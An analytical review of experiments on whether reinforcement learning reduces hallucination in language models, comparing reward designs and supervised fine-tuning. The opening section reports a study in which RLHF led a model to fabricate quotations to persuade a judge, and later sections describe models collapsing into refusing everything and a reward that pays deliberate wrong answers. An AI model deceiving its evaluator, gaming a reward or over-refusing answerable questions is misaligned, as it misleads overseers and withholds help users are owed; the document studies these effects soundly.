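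The critics repeated the story experiment, this time giving both the model and the reward model the full text. They also switched to a model that could read longer texts and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% before RL to 72% after it, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%.

When the critics again shortened the stories for the model and hid them from the reward model, but kept their other changes, accuracy dropped considerably, yet the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The choice of model or the added reasoning must have contributed to that reversal along with the full stories. The critics also repeated only one of the experiments, leaving out the tests with human evaluators, the version of the story task with a specially trained reward model, and the RL training on programs.

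Wen and colleagues replied that popular RL software often truncates text, and that smaller companies may not be able to afford anything else. They had withheld the story from the task-specific reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. They still consider the result an example of unintended deception. The critics answered that the paper mentioned neither the truncation nor the withheld story, and that it claimed *standard* RLHF has this effect. The critics are right on that point, because a company would treat it as a bug if its model were being trained to answer questions about stories the model couldn't read.

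However, the faulty version of Wen and colleagues' experiment is unintentionally informative about hallucination. The model lacked the facts it needed, the judge couldn't check the answer, and the required format didn't allow "I don't know." A chatbot is in much the same position when someone asks about an obscure film that neither it nor the rater knows. According to the critics, the model responded by settling on one letter and supporting it with invented quotations. In the corrected version, RL still rewarded whatever the judge preferred, but the judge could check answers against the story, and the model learned to answer more accurately.

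## Experiments with reinforcement learning that rewards factual accuracy and abstention

Schulman's remedy requires a way to detect false answers and a model that is allowed to decline to answer. Researchers can meet both requirements by checking answers against a key or with an automatic fact-checker, and by giving "I don't know" a separate score. Comparing the result fairly with supervised training is harder. Relabeling, which replaces answers the model doesn't know with "I don't know" in the training data, already removes many wrong answers without RL, so a model fine-tuned only on correct answers is too weak a baseline. A model may also give fewer wrong answers simply because it answers fewer questions, rather than because it answers more accurately.

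### One model, several targets and rewards

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) varied both the supervised targets and the RL reward, starting from the same pretrained model, Llama 2 7B. They used MMLU and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. For each trivia question, they sampled 12 answers from the pretrained model and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong.

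They expected a fine-tuned model to treat unfamiliar questions much alike. It has no basis for the individual answers, but it can lower its average loss by learning what kind of response usually goes with such questions. They call this a "blind guess" and define it as

P_unf = the P that minimizes Σ L(P, s_i)

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, L is the loss and s_i is the target or reward for example i. In SFT, the blind guess is the mix of target answers found among the unfamiliar examples. In RL, it is whatever response earns the most reward on them on average.

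In a test on MMLU, Kang and colleagues found that a model's guesses on unfamiliar questions followed the answers to unfamiliar questions in its training data. They trained two models, each on a different dataset. In both datasets, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D. The correct answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly in the first dataset, but were half B and half C in the second. Both models favored the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved toward 25% for each letter, and the second model's moved toward 50% B and 50% C. To do this, the network must carry some signal of which questions it can't answer, and the case for RL also requires such a signal.

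On TriviaQA, they compared three supervised datasets and two rewards.

| Training | Behavior as questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| SFT, correct answer to every question | more wrong answers |
| SFT, "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions | more "I don't know" |
| SFT, equally many "I don't know" labels, assigned at random | no change in how often it declined |
| RL, +2 correct, −3 wrong, −3 abstaining | more guesses |
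| RL, +2 correct, −3 wrong, 0 abstaining | more "I don't know" |

Schulman's view that demonstrations can teach a model to express uncertainty but not when to do so holds for demonstrations written without regard to what the model knows, as with the random labels. When the labels matched the model's knowledge, supervised training also taught the model when to express uncertainty.

Both RL runs used PPO and the same penalty for a wrong answer. On a four-choice question, a random guess earns −1.75 on average (0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3), which is better than abstaining if an abstention earns −3, but worse if it earns 0. RL and negative feedback were therefore not enough to stop the guessing unless a wrong answer also scored lower than an abstention.

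Kang and colleagues started RL from a supervised model that already said "I don't know" 40% of the time on TriviaQA, so RL did not have to introduce abstention in these runs. They also did not test whether RL with the better reward was more accurate about when to abstain than SFT with matched labels, although both pushed the model toward the same behavior.

### When the scorer has to guess too

Relabeling works less well for long answers, because a good target answer has to keep the claims the model knows and leave out the rest, whereas RL only needs a score for each answer. Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with RL to write short biographies and plot summaries. They scored these with FActScore, an automatic tool that splits a text into single claims and checks each one. A true claim added 2 points and a false one subtracted 3, so including a claim raised the expected score only if the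 claim had more than a 60% chance of being true.

FActScore was too slow and expensive to run on every answer during RL, so the researchers trained reward models on 10,000 answers that FActScore had checked. A reward model is also a fine-tuned language model, and it guesses when it can't verify a claim. If most such claims in its training data are true, it learns to give unfamiliar claims high scores.

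This happened when they trained the reward model on answers from GPT-3.5. The reward model scored answers on unfamiliar topics far too high. Those training answers were, in effect, "Solo" examples for it. They fixed this by training the reward model on answers from Llama 2 7B itself. Topics unfamiliar to the reward model were then also unfamiliar to Llama 2 7B, so the answers about them were mostly wrong and the reward model learned to give them low scores.

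In biographies, 47% of claims were true after SFT, 53% after RL with the judge trained on GPT-3.5's answers, and 64% after RL with the cautious judge. For plots, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. The intended reward was +2 for a true claim and −3 for a false one. Under that reward, a model that is right 53% of the time loses about a third of a point per claim, so it would have scored higher by writing nothing. A model that is right 64% of the time gains about 0.2 points per claim.

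The models trained with the cautious judge made at least as many true claims as the SFT models and far fewer false ones. When asked about the film *The Whales of August*, the SFT model placed two elderly sisters in a fictional town called Eastport. The RL model wrote only that two elderly sisters live together in Maine.

However, the SFT models had learned to reproduce the first sentences of Wikipedia articles, whether or not Llama 2 knew the facts in them. The improvement therefore combines the benefit of fitting the training to the model's knowledge with any benefit of RL. Supervised training on Becker and colleagues' filtered biographies is a fairer comparison. Filtering also made the remaining claims more reliable, but about half of the supported claims were lost, whereas Kang and colleagues avoided such a loss. The two experiments used different models and prompts, so this only weakly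 suggests that RL handles long answers better.

### TruthRL against supervised training

The best-known direct comparison is *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which used GRPO to train two models that had already been post-trained, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Its binary reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Its ternary reward was the same, except that an abstention received 0.

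One supervised baseline was trained to give the correct answer to every question. Another, called R-Tuning, was trained to answer "I don't know" when all 256 sampled answers to a question were wrong. A third, rejection sampling fine-tuning, used the same rule but trained on the model's own written reasoning, using only samples that ended in the desired response. All the models were trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other sets. The prompt always included the option to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

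The table gives closed-book results averaged over the four test sets, with abstentions computed as the remainder.

| Training | Llama: correct | Llama: wrong | Llama: declined | Qwen: correct | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| SFT, correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
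| SFT, own reasoning | 31.7% | 56.8% | 11.5% | 23.8% | 48.4% | 27.8% |
| RL, binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| RL, ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The binary reward produced the most correct answers, but it also almost eliminated abstention, so wrong answers increased too. With the ternary reward, Llama gave about as many correct answers as before training and less than half as many wrong ones. Nearly all of that reduction came from declining to answer, but the model mostly declined questions it would otherwise have got wrong, so the share of its answers that were correct rose from 38% to 60%.

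Llama declined to answer almost as often after R-Tuning as after training with the ternary reward, so the two methods can be compared fairly. After R-Tuning, only 37% of Llama's answers were right, no better than before training, so withholding answers at random would have worked about as well. R-Tuning did help Qwen, raising the share of its answers that were right from 27% to 46%, but the ternary reward raised it to 59%, and Qwen answered more questions than it did after R-Tuning.

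These supervised labels depended on what the model knew, so this comparison is stronger evidence for RL than one with ordinary SFT. But the baseline was still at a disadvantage, because it was trained to answer any question the model had gotten right even once in 256 tries, whereas the ternary reward favors answering only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Yang and colleagues' adjustable cutoff would have removed this mismatch.

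SFT was also handicapped because training on bare answers seems to have damaged the model's reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy fell from 83.0% to 16.3% after ordinary SFT. After R-Tuning, the model declined to answer 91.3% of the problems, while the model trained with the ternary reward solved 84.6%. Training on the model's own reasoning avoided most of this damage, with accuracy at 79.5%, but barely changed how often Llama bluffed on factual questions.

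When Wei and colleagues gave the model retrieved web pages, RL also improved its answers. On CRAG, Llama's wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and its correct ones rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, so roughly a third of the drop in errors came from more correct answers and the rest from more abstentions.

They also varied the reward for abstaining in this setting. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. As the threshold formula predicts, the model declined more questions as the reward rose (15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7%), and its wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%.

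### Which part of the method matters

RL with a ternary reward differs from relabeling in several ways at once. It uses wrong answers as negative examples, keeps sampling new answers from the changing model, and explicitly scores errors below abstentions. This lower score for errors is clearly necessary, since both Kang and colleagues and Wei and colleagues found that the same algorithm produced guessing when wrong answers and abstentions scored the same. Wei and colleagues also tried ordinary RLHF, which left Llama wrong on 57.8% of the closed-book questions, slightly more than before training.

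Preference training can add negative examples without continual sampling. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian and colleagues used DPO on pairs of answers ranked by factual accuracy. Lin and colleagues attributed added falsehoods to both stages of ordinary training, so in *FLAME* (2024) they made both SFT and preference training sensitive to factuality.

Wei and colleagues compared their method with a version of DPO. For questions that Llama had answered wrongly in every sample, they trained it to prefer "I don't know" over one of its wrong answers. For the other questions, they trained it to prefer a correct answer over a wrong one. When Llama was given retrieved pages, an average of 54.1% of its responses across the four test sets were wrong before training, compared with 48.8% after R-Tuning and 51.1% after DPO. Adding rejected answers from a fixed set therefore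 did not improve on supervised labels.

Drawing fresh pairs from the updated model helped more. Wrong answers fell to 48.7%, 45.7% and 31.7% over three rounds, then rose to 42.8% in the fourth. GRPO with the ternary reward, which samples continually, reduced wrong answers to 18.8%. This suggests that fresh samples are important, though DPO and GRPO differ in other ways that could account for part of the gap.

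*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) provides the cleanest test of RL against SFT with matched labels. Two of its baselines used the same training data, which separated known from unknown questions by semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. One was trained with SFT and the other with GRPO, an RL algorithm. An and Xu scored both on keeping the original model's correct answers and abstaining where that model had been wrong, with 100 as a perfect score.

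| Test questions | Llama 3 8B: SFT | Llama 3 8B: RL | Qwen2.5 7B: SFT | Qwen2.5 7B: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (used in training) | 76.6 | 73.9 | 76.5 | 79.0 |
| TriviaQA | 47.7 | 65.0 | 45.4 | 72.0 |
| Natural Questions | 40.0 | 49.5 | 47.2 | 55.3 |
| SciQ | 31.0 | 57.0 | 54.0 | 61.0 |

On the kind of question used in training, neither method was consistently better. On the other three question sets, RL did better in every comparison, often by a wide margin, because the models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) declined to answer far too often. SFT cut Llama's correct answers on TriviaQA from 68.4% to 24.0%, while RL cut them to 47.3%.

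*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference in transfer after training on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. On a multiple-choice science test that Llama had answered with 81.7% accuracy, R-Tuning led it to decline 87.8% of the questions. The ternary reward led it to decline 18.1% and left accuracy at 71.9%. The results fit, but don't establish, the explanation that SFT may teach a model to say "I don't know" to certain kinds of questions, while RL may tie that choice more closely to how well the model's own attempts go.

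Labeling the questions a model fails before training seems to add little once the reward ranks abstaining above a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues tried rewarding abstention with +1 on questions the original model had always failed. This lowered wrong answers from 47.7% to 38.3% with the binary reward but left them unchanged, at about 19%, with the ternary reward. They think the labels go out of date as the model learns.

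The scorer matters a great deal. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged correctness with a simple rule-based check, the trained model declined about 96% of the CRAG questions and got essentially none right. Such a check can reject a correct answer because of its wording. Suppose it rejects a share m of correct answers. Under the +1/0/−1 reward, answering then pays only if the chance of being right is above

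p > 1 / (2 − 2m)

If the checker marks 20% of correct answers wrong (m = 0.2), the confidence a model needs before answering is worthwhile rises from 50% to 62.5%. At m = 0.5 it reaches 100%, and the model gets the most reward by never answering. An overly strict checker therefore encourages a model to abstain. Human raters who miss errors have the opposite effect and encourage it to bluff.

### Policies that stop answering

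A model can also stop answering when the scorer works. Gao and colleagues found that the ternary reward often increased abstention and lowered accuracy early in training. Many of the early groups that GRPO sampled contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining earned the highest reward in those groups. In runs that used 64 questions per update, the model soon abstained on everything. Learning then stopped because every response earned the same reward, leaving GRPO no differences to compare.

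The paper's own method, KARL, bases the reward on the whole group of answers sampled for a question. If any answer in the group is correct, correct answers earn +1, while wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers −1. Training begins with a simple binary reward on half of the data, so that the model learns to answer accurately before it learns to abstain. The closed-book results on Natural Questions follow.

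| Training | Llama: correct | Llama: wrong | Llama: declined | Qwen: correct | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 18.4% | 56.8% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 87.4% |
| RL, binary | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| RL, ternary | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

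On Llama, KARL gave more correct answers than the untrained model and less than a third as many wrong ones, so it improved both answers and abstention. On Qwen, most of its extra correct answers came with extra errors. If each wrong answer cancels one correct answer, the ternary reward scores 6.8 on Qwen and KARL scores 2.1. Gao and colleagues rank KARL higher because they use a different reliability score, which heavily penalizes a model for declining to answer too often. An and Xu argue that this score encourages hallucination.

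KARL's reward also sets a lower threshold for guessing than the ternary reward does. If the other seven samples in a group of eight are all attempts, abstaining earns more than guessing only when (1 − p)⁷ > p, where p is the chance of being right. This holds when p is below about 20%. Much of the difference between KARL and the ternary reward may therefore come from how much risk each reward encourages.

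One of Gao and colleagues' variants confirms that RL can reinforce abstention only if the model sometimes abstains during training. When the first stage used the binary reward on all of the data, Llama stopped abstaining altogether. The second stage rewarded abstention, but Llama never resumed it because none of the samples contained an abstention to reward.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) saw both kinds of failure in smaller models. They varied the reward for abstaining on medical exam questions with an added "I don't know" option. Granite 3.3 2B declined none of the questions at a reward of −0.5, 7% at −0.25, 78% at 0 and all of them at 0.3. Qwen3 4B changed more gradually, from none to 41%. At 0.3, Qwen3's wrong answers had fallen from 27.3% before training to 10.3%, but its correct answers had also fallen, from 65.4% to 48.0%. The tests had only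 about 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but Granite's jump is too large to be chance.

On open-ended math problems, Granite almost never abstained before training, and RL didn't teach it to. Its wrong answers still fell from 54% to 34%, because it solved more problems. Jha and colleagues then tried supervised examples of abstention before RL, as Schulman had recommended. When a random 30% of the examples were labeled "I don't know", the final model got 35% of the problems right and 26% wrong. When the problems that Granite had failed were given that label instead, the final model got 21.3% right and 33.7% wrong. Jha and colleagues attribute the worse result to the number of "I don't know" labels, since the second model was already abstaining about 60% of the time when RL began. If wrong answers are subtracted from correct ones, both models scored lower than the model trained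 with RL alone.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, give a mathematical account of why a model may stay silent once it gets there. Let v be the log-odds that the model attempts a question, p the matching probability and m the average reward for attempting. If v₀ is the starting value of v and β is the weight of the KL penalty, training pushes v with a force of

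p(1 − p) · [m − β(v − v₀)]

The factor in front is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.0001 at p = 0.0001. As p approaches zero, both the reward for answering and the effect of the KL penalty shrink.

If the model could set v separately for each question, it would still learn to answer the ones it knows. But a network shares much of the decision whether to answer across questions. When answering every question earns a negative average reward, training on the hard questions lowers the chance of answering any question. The average reward rises toward zero as the model abstains more often, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

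Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B, restricting its first token to a choice between answering and refusing. They tracked 500 held-out questions of a kind the model usually answers correctly. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of attempting one of these questions fell from nearly 100% to under 1%. When forced to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. The collapse did not occur when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, but began answering again after more than 6,000 steps.

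Here, training on unfamiliar questions taught the model to answer nothing, which is the opposite of Schulman's worry that imitation training on such questions would teach a model to answer everything.

The same paper describes a problem with high penalties for wrong answers. Suppose the penalty is 9, so that the model should answer only when its confidence is above 90%. If seven of eight samples abstain and one attempts an answer, GRPO's normalization gives the attempt a value of +√7 if it is right and −√7 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. The model then learns to answer whenever its confidence is above 50%.

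TruthRL used a penalty of 1, for which the intended threshold is 50% anyway. Che and colleagues suggest that it also avoided collapse because answering every question may not have lost reward on its training data. This is plausible when the model was given retrieved pages, because Llama then began with more correct answers than wrong ones on CRAG. Without those pages, it began with 40.1% correct and 44.5% wrong, yet it still answered more than half of the questions after training. Unlike the models in Che's experiment, it could reason before deciding whether to answer. Che and colleagues did not test refusals made after reasoning.

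Their proposed repair removes abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence q, and the developer withholds low-confidence answers afterward. The reward is RLCR's with a constant added and a weight α on correctness (z is again 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one):

R = αz + 1 − (q − z)²

The weight on correctness, α, has to be above 1. With α = 0, a model that honestly reports a 30% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.79, but it could get 1 by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting 0%. With α = 2, the average reward is 1.39 at 30% and only 1 at 0%, so the model has an incentive to answer correctly. In the experiments with the small model, the share of questions it could answer above the confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, while accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The confidence came from a separate readout of the network's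 internal state, so the result doesn't show that the model can state its confidence in words.

### Better answers or better abstention

Most of these comparisons involve models that answer different numbers of questions, which makes their error rates hard to compare. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, fixed the share of questions answered, c, and divided the error rate among those answers into parts:

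error rate = e₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) · D

Here e₀ is the share of questions the original model gets wrong, and D is the share of withheld questions that it would have gotten wrong. A is the net number of answers training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered.

Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions wrong if it answered them all, but it must decline 40. If it would have missed 34 of the 40 it declines (D = 85%), it makes 6 errors in its 60 answers, an error rate of 10%. If training also corrects 3 more of those 60 answers than it makes wrong (A = 5%), the error rate falls to 5%.

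The measured values are close to these figures. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, D averaged 84.3% for models trained with TruthRL's reward. For the same starting models without this training, plus an outside rule that withheld low-confidence answers, D was 59.5% when confidence was measured by word probabilities and 84.6% when it was measured by semantic entropy. So RL had no advantage over a good outside measure in choosing which questions to decline. Its advantage came from A, which averaged 5.1% and was positive in every case.

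I find this the most informative result in the group. RL still has a practical benefit, because measuring semantic entropy requires several answers to each question, while a trained model can decline on its first attempt. RL did teach these models when to abstain, but it mostly gave them a faster way to use information that sampling could already extract.

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) reports a similar pattern for questions with missing information or false premises, such as a request for x² + y when nothing defines y. These questions have no answer however much the model knows, so people can write matched labels without testing the model, and Schulman's reason for needing RL doesn't apply. Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B with SFT followed by RL. They compared it with the same model after longer SFT that included reasoning that a much stronger model wrote for the RL training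 questions.

The SFT model refused 78.4% of the unanswerable questions and 24.1% of the answerable ones, while the RL model refused 68.1% and 20.4%. By this measure, SFT distinguished the two kinds of question slightly better. The RL model's advantage was again in giving more accurate answers. It got 57.2% of the answerable questions right, compared with 47.1% for SFT.

On answerable questions, their reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know." A model that doesn't know the answer therefore scores higher by guessing than by saying so, which is why this reward shouldn't be used unchanged for unfamiliar facts.

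Relabeling had its usual drawback in Cheng and colleagues' *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024). According to Liang and colleagues' summary, accuracy rose on the questions the model chose to answer but fell over the full set of questions.

If RL mainly improves answers, a developer could use it only for that and handle abstention separately. Zhang and colleagues trained models with a binary reward, then used a probe, a small classifier applied to the network's internal state, to withhold answers that were likely to be wrong. They trained the comparison methods from the same starting models on the same data. When the methods answered the same share of questions, the error rate of Zhang and colleagues' method was on average 8.1 percentage points lower than R-Tuning's and 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's.

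Their method beat TruthRL in only 17 of 27 comparisons, but it lets a developer change how cautious the system is without retraining. In their tests, TruthRL's answer rate barely changed when they retrained it with different rewards for abstaining, though it changed noticeably in Wei and colleagues' own test. The probe learns from graded examples of the model's own answers, so the approach still relies on the kind of feedback Schulman wanted, but it doesn't use RL to decide when to abstain.

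## Experiments with reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers

Rewards that rank "I don't know" above a wrong answer are still unusual. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, mostly learn from a simpler reward. They train on math problems, programming tasks and other questions whose answers a program can check, and they receive a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It avoids a major weakness of RLHF, because a confident tone can't raise the reward for a wrong answer.

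Rewarding only correct answers gives "I don't know" a score of 0, the same as a wrong answer. In GRPO, abstentions score below average when their group contains a correct answer, so they become less likely on questions the model can sometimes answer. Nothing changes when the group contains no correct answer, so this reward never makes abstaining more likely. Whether the model also stops abstaining on questions it can't answer depends on how it generalizes.

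### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured this effect directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They used RL to train two base models (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) and two instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) on about 40,000 competition math problems. They prompted each model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

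They tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions. The first, SUM, consists of competition problems that OpenAI's o3-mini altered so that they no longer had a definite answer. In one original problem, the task is to find which number was erased from a list of consecutive integers, given the average of the rest. The altered version omits where the list starts. After ordinary RL, a model assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37. The second set, UMWP, contains 600 unanswerable word problems that people had labeled. The third, SelfAware, contains 1,032 factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located.

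All four models refused less often after RL. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the UMWP problems before RL and 8% after it, and Shi and colleagues report declines of more than 80% in other cases. However, none of the models refused often before RL. Their average refusal rates were between 0 and about 20%.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with altered ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a point. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for ordinary RL and the second is for RL with the altered problems. The last column is an average over five sets of solvable math problems, computed from the paper's results.

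| Model | Refused: UMWP | Refused: SelfAware | Refused: SUM | Solvable problems correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 33.8% → 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 49.4% → 47.2% |

For three of the models, the change greatly increased refusals and lowered accuracy by two to four points. The smallest model's behavior barely changed until altered problems made up 30% of its training data. At 50%, accuracy fell much further. Llama's was about 25%, compared with 36% when it trained on no altered problems.

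The reward explains this drawback. Suppose a problem has a chance u of being unanswerable, as far as the model can tell, and the model has a chance p of solving it if it is answerable. Refusing earns u on average, and answering earns (1 − u)p. If the model can't distinguish the two kinds of problem, it does best to refuse whenever p is below about 11% if 10% of the problems are altered, and to refuse everything if 50% are. The labels were also imperfect. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's alterations and found that about 13% failed to produce a proper unanswerable problem.

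The SelfAware results are hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues present them as evidence that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge, since the training problems were all mathematical. But a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to all factual questions would score 100% on SelfAware, and the experiment would not reveal the problem because every answerable question in its tests was also mathematical.

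People can label these problems without testing the model, as with Liang and colleagues' unanswerable questions but unlike the unfamiliar facts in Schulman's argument. Shi and colleagues' reward addresses only questions that nobody can answer. If a problem has an answer, "I don't know" still earns 0, however little the model knows. A model could therefore become very good at noticing missing conditions and still invent film titles.

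Even so, the experiment shows that using RL does little by itself to determine whether a model refuses unanswerable questions. With the same algorithm and starting models, changing a tenth of the problems and the reward for them took Qwen2.5-7B from refusing almost none of these questions to refusing most of them.

### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in released models. The benchmark's 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some leave out a necessary fact. For example, one asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. Others contain a false premise, depend on personal opinion, concern events after the model's training, or have no known answer. A small language model judged whether each response abstained, and it was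 right in 88% of the cases that people checked.

The best-known result comes from comparing two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1 32B, with the instruction-tuned models they came from. On questions the models should have declined to answer, the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even in math and science, where reasoning training had made them better at solvable problems.

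Both models learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning on reasoning that a stronger model had written, not through RL. The 24% drop, which people often take as evidence against RL, is therefore more directly evidence about imitation. However, the stronger model had gone through RL, and some effects of that training may have carried over to the two models.

The same paper has better evidence about RL from its test of Tülu 3, a series of open models with a published checkpoint after each training stage. SFT and then preference training with DPO raised abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question, but the RLVR stage that followed lowered it. Results were consistent in a larger version with 70 billion parameters. Abstention on questions with missing context, however, fell sharply during SFT, before any RL. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the SFT data contained few such questions.

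Newer models show a similar gap. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six pairs of reasoning and instruction-tuned models, including versions of Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Phi-4-mini. The prompt included a warning that information might be missing. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the instruction-tuned models were on average better at abstaining. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning training, which took several forms across these pairs, including supervised training alone.

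### Does longer thinking cause the problem?

A reasoning model differs from its counterpart in what it learned and in how much it writes before answering. Kirichenko and colleagues varied the length by cutting off s1.1's reasoning at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With more reasoning, the model solved more problems, but its abstention stayed about the same on one set of altered math problems and got worse on another. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

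Reasoning length appears to be a minor factor in later tests. *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks answers against a reference world, found that GPT-5.5 hallucinated 4.8% of the time without reasoning and between 4.8% and 5.0% of the time with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% to about 8% with reasoning, with most of the increase on questions about causes.

*PhantomBench* (2026) comes closer to Schulman's "Solo" example because it asks about invented terms and entities, and these questions look like any others about an unfamiliar subject. The reasoning models made things up more often than the non-reasoning ones. They were more likely to abstain when asked whether the thing existed, but failed much more often when asked about a meaning, date or place. Yet giving a model more room to reason didn't raise the rate. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, hallucinated less at its medium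 reasoning setting than at its low one.

A model's reasoning often contains doubts that its final answer should reflect. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in the chains of thought than in the final answers, which stayed definite. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept going. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain. These findings are consistent with a reward that gives no credit for acting on doubt.

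Tsvilodub and colleagues used a different reward to train four small reasoning models with GRPO on a mix of questions, about 60% of them unanswerable. The reward combined a score for the outcome with a penalty for continuing to reason after the model had settled whether any information was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, the chains of thought became 44% shorter, and the models answered about as well as before.

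### Supervised traces or RL

DeepSeek reported that its reasoning model R1 did better than its predecessor on a factual test, while OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 hallucinated more than the older o1. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to explain such differences by the order of training stages. They sorted released reasoning models into three groups and compared each model with a non-reasoning counterpart on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, without giving the models any source text.

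| Training for reasoning | Example | SimpleQA correct | TriviaQA correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RL | DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| SFT, then RL | GLM-4-32B-Base → Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| RL only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| RL only | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| SFT only | Llama-3.1-8B → R1 distilled version | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |

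All four models trained with both SFT and RL became more accurate. Each of the three RL-only models and five SFT-only models lost accuracy on at least one test. Yao and colleagues conclude that using both stages generally reduces hallucination and that using either alone increases it.

The evidence for this is weaker than the pattern suggests. Accuracy doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions, so a model that guessed more often could gain accuracy while making more false statements. Some of the lost accuracy may also not come from hallucination. About 15% of DeepMath-Zero's failures on TriviaQA involved repeating the same flawed thought, sometimes until the model reached its length limit without answering. If all of these failures ended without an answer, they would account for roughly half of its 20-point drop.

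The comparisons also mix several changes together. R1 didn't start from the version of V3 in the table, and Yao and colleagues compared Qwen3-32B with itself in non-reasoning mode, which tests the effect of thinking before answering rather than the effect of training. Of the four models with both stages, only the larger GLM model was compared with the model it was trained from. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they used released models rather than running the training stages themselves.

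The paper also reports that a probe of the network's internal state predicted correctness less well in the RL-only and SFT-only models. However, the probe's scores are almost identical to the models' TriviaQA scores. One is 15.5%, far below what a classifier with two options could score by always choosing the more common one. This looks like an error in the table, and the result shouldn't count for much until someone repeats it.

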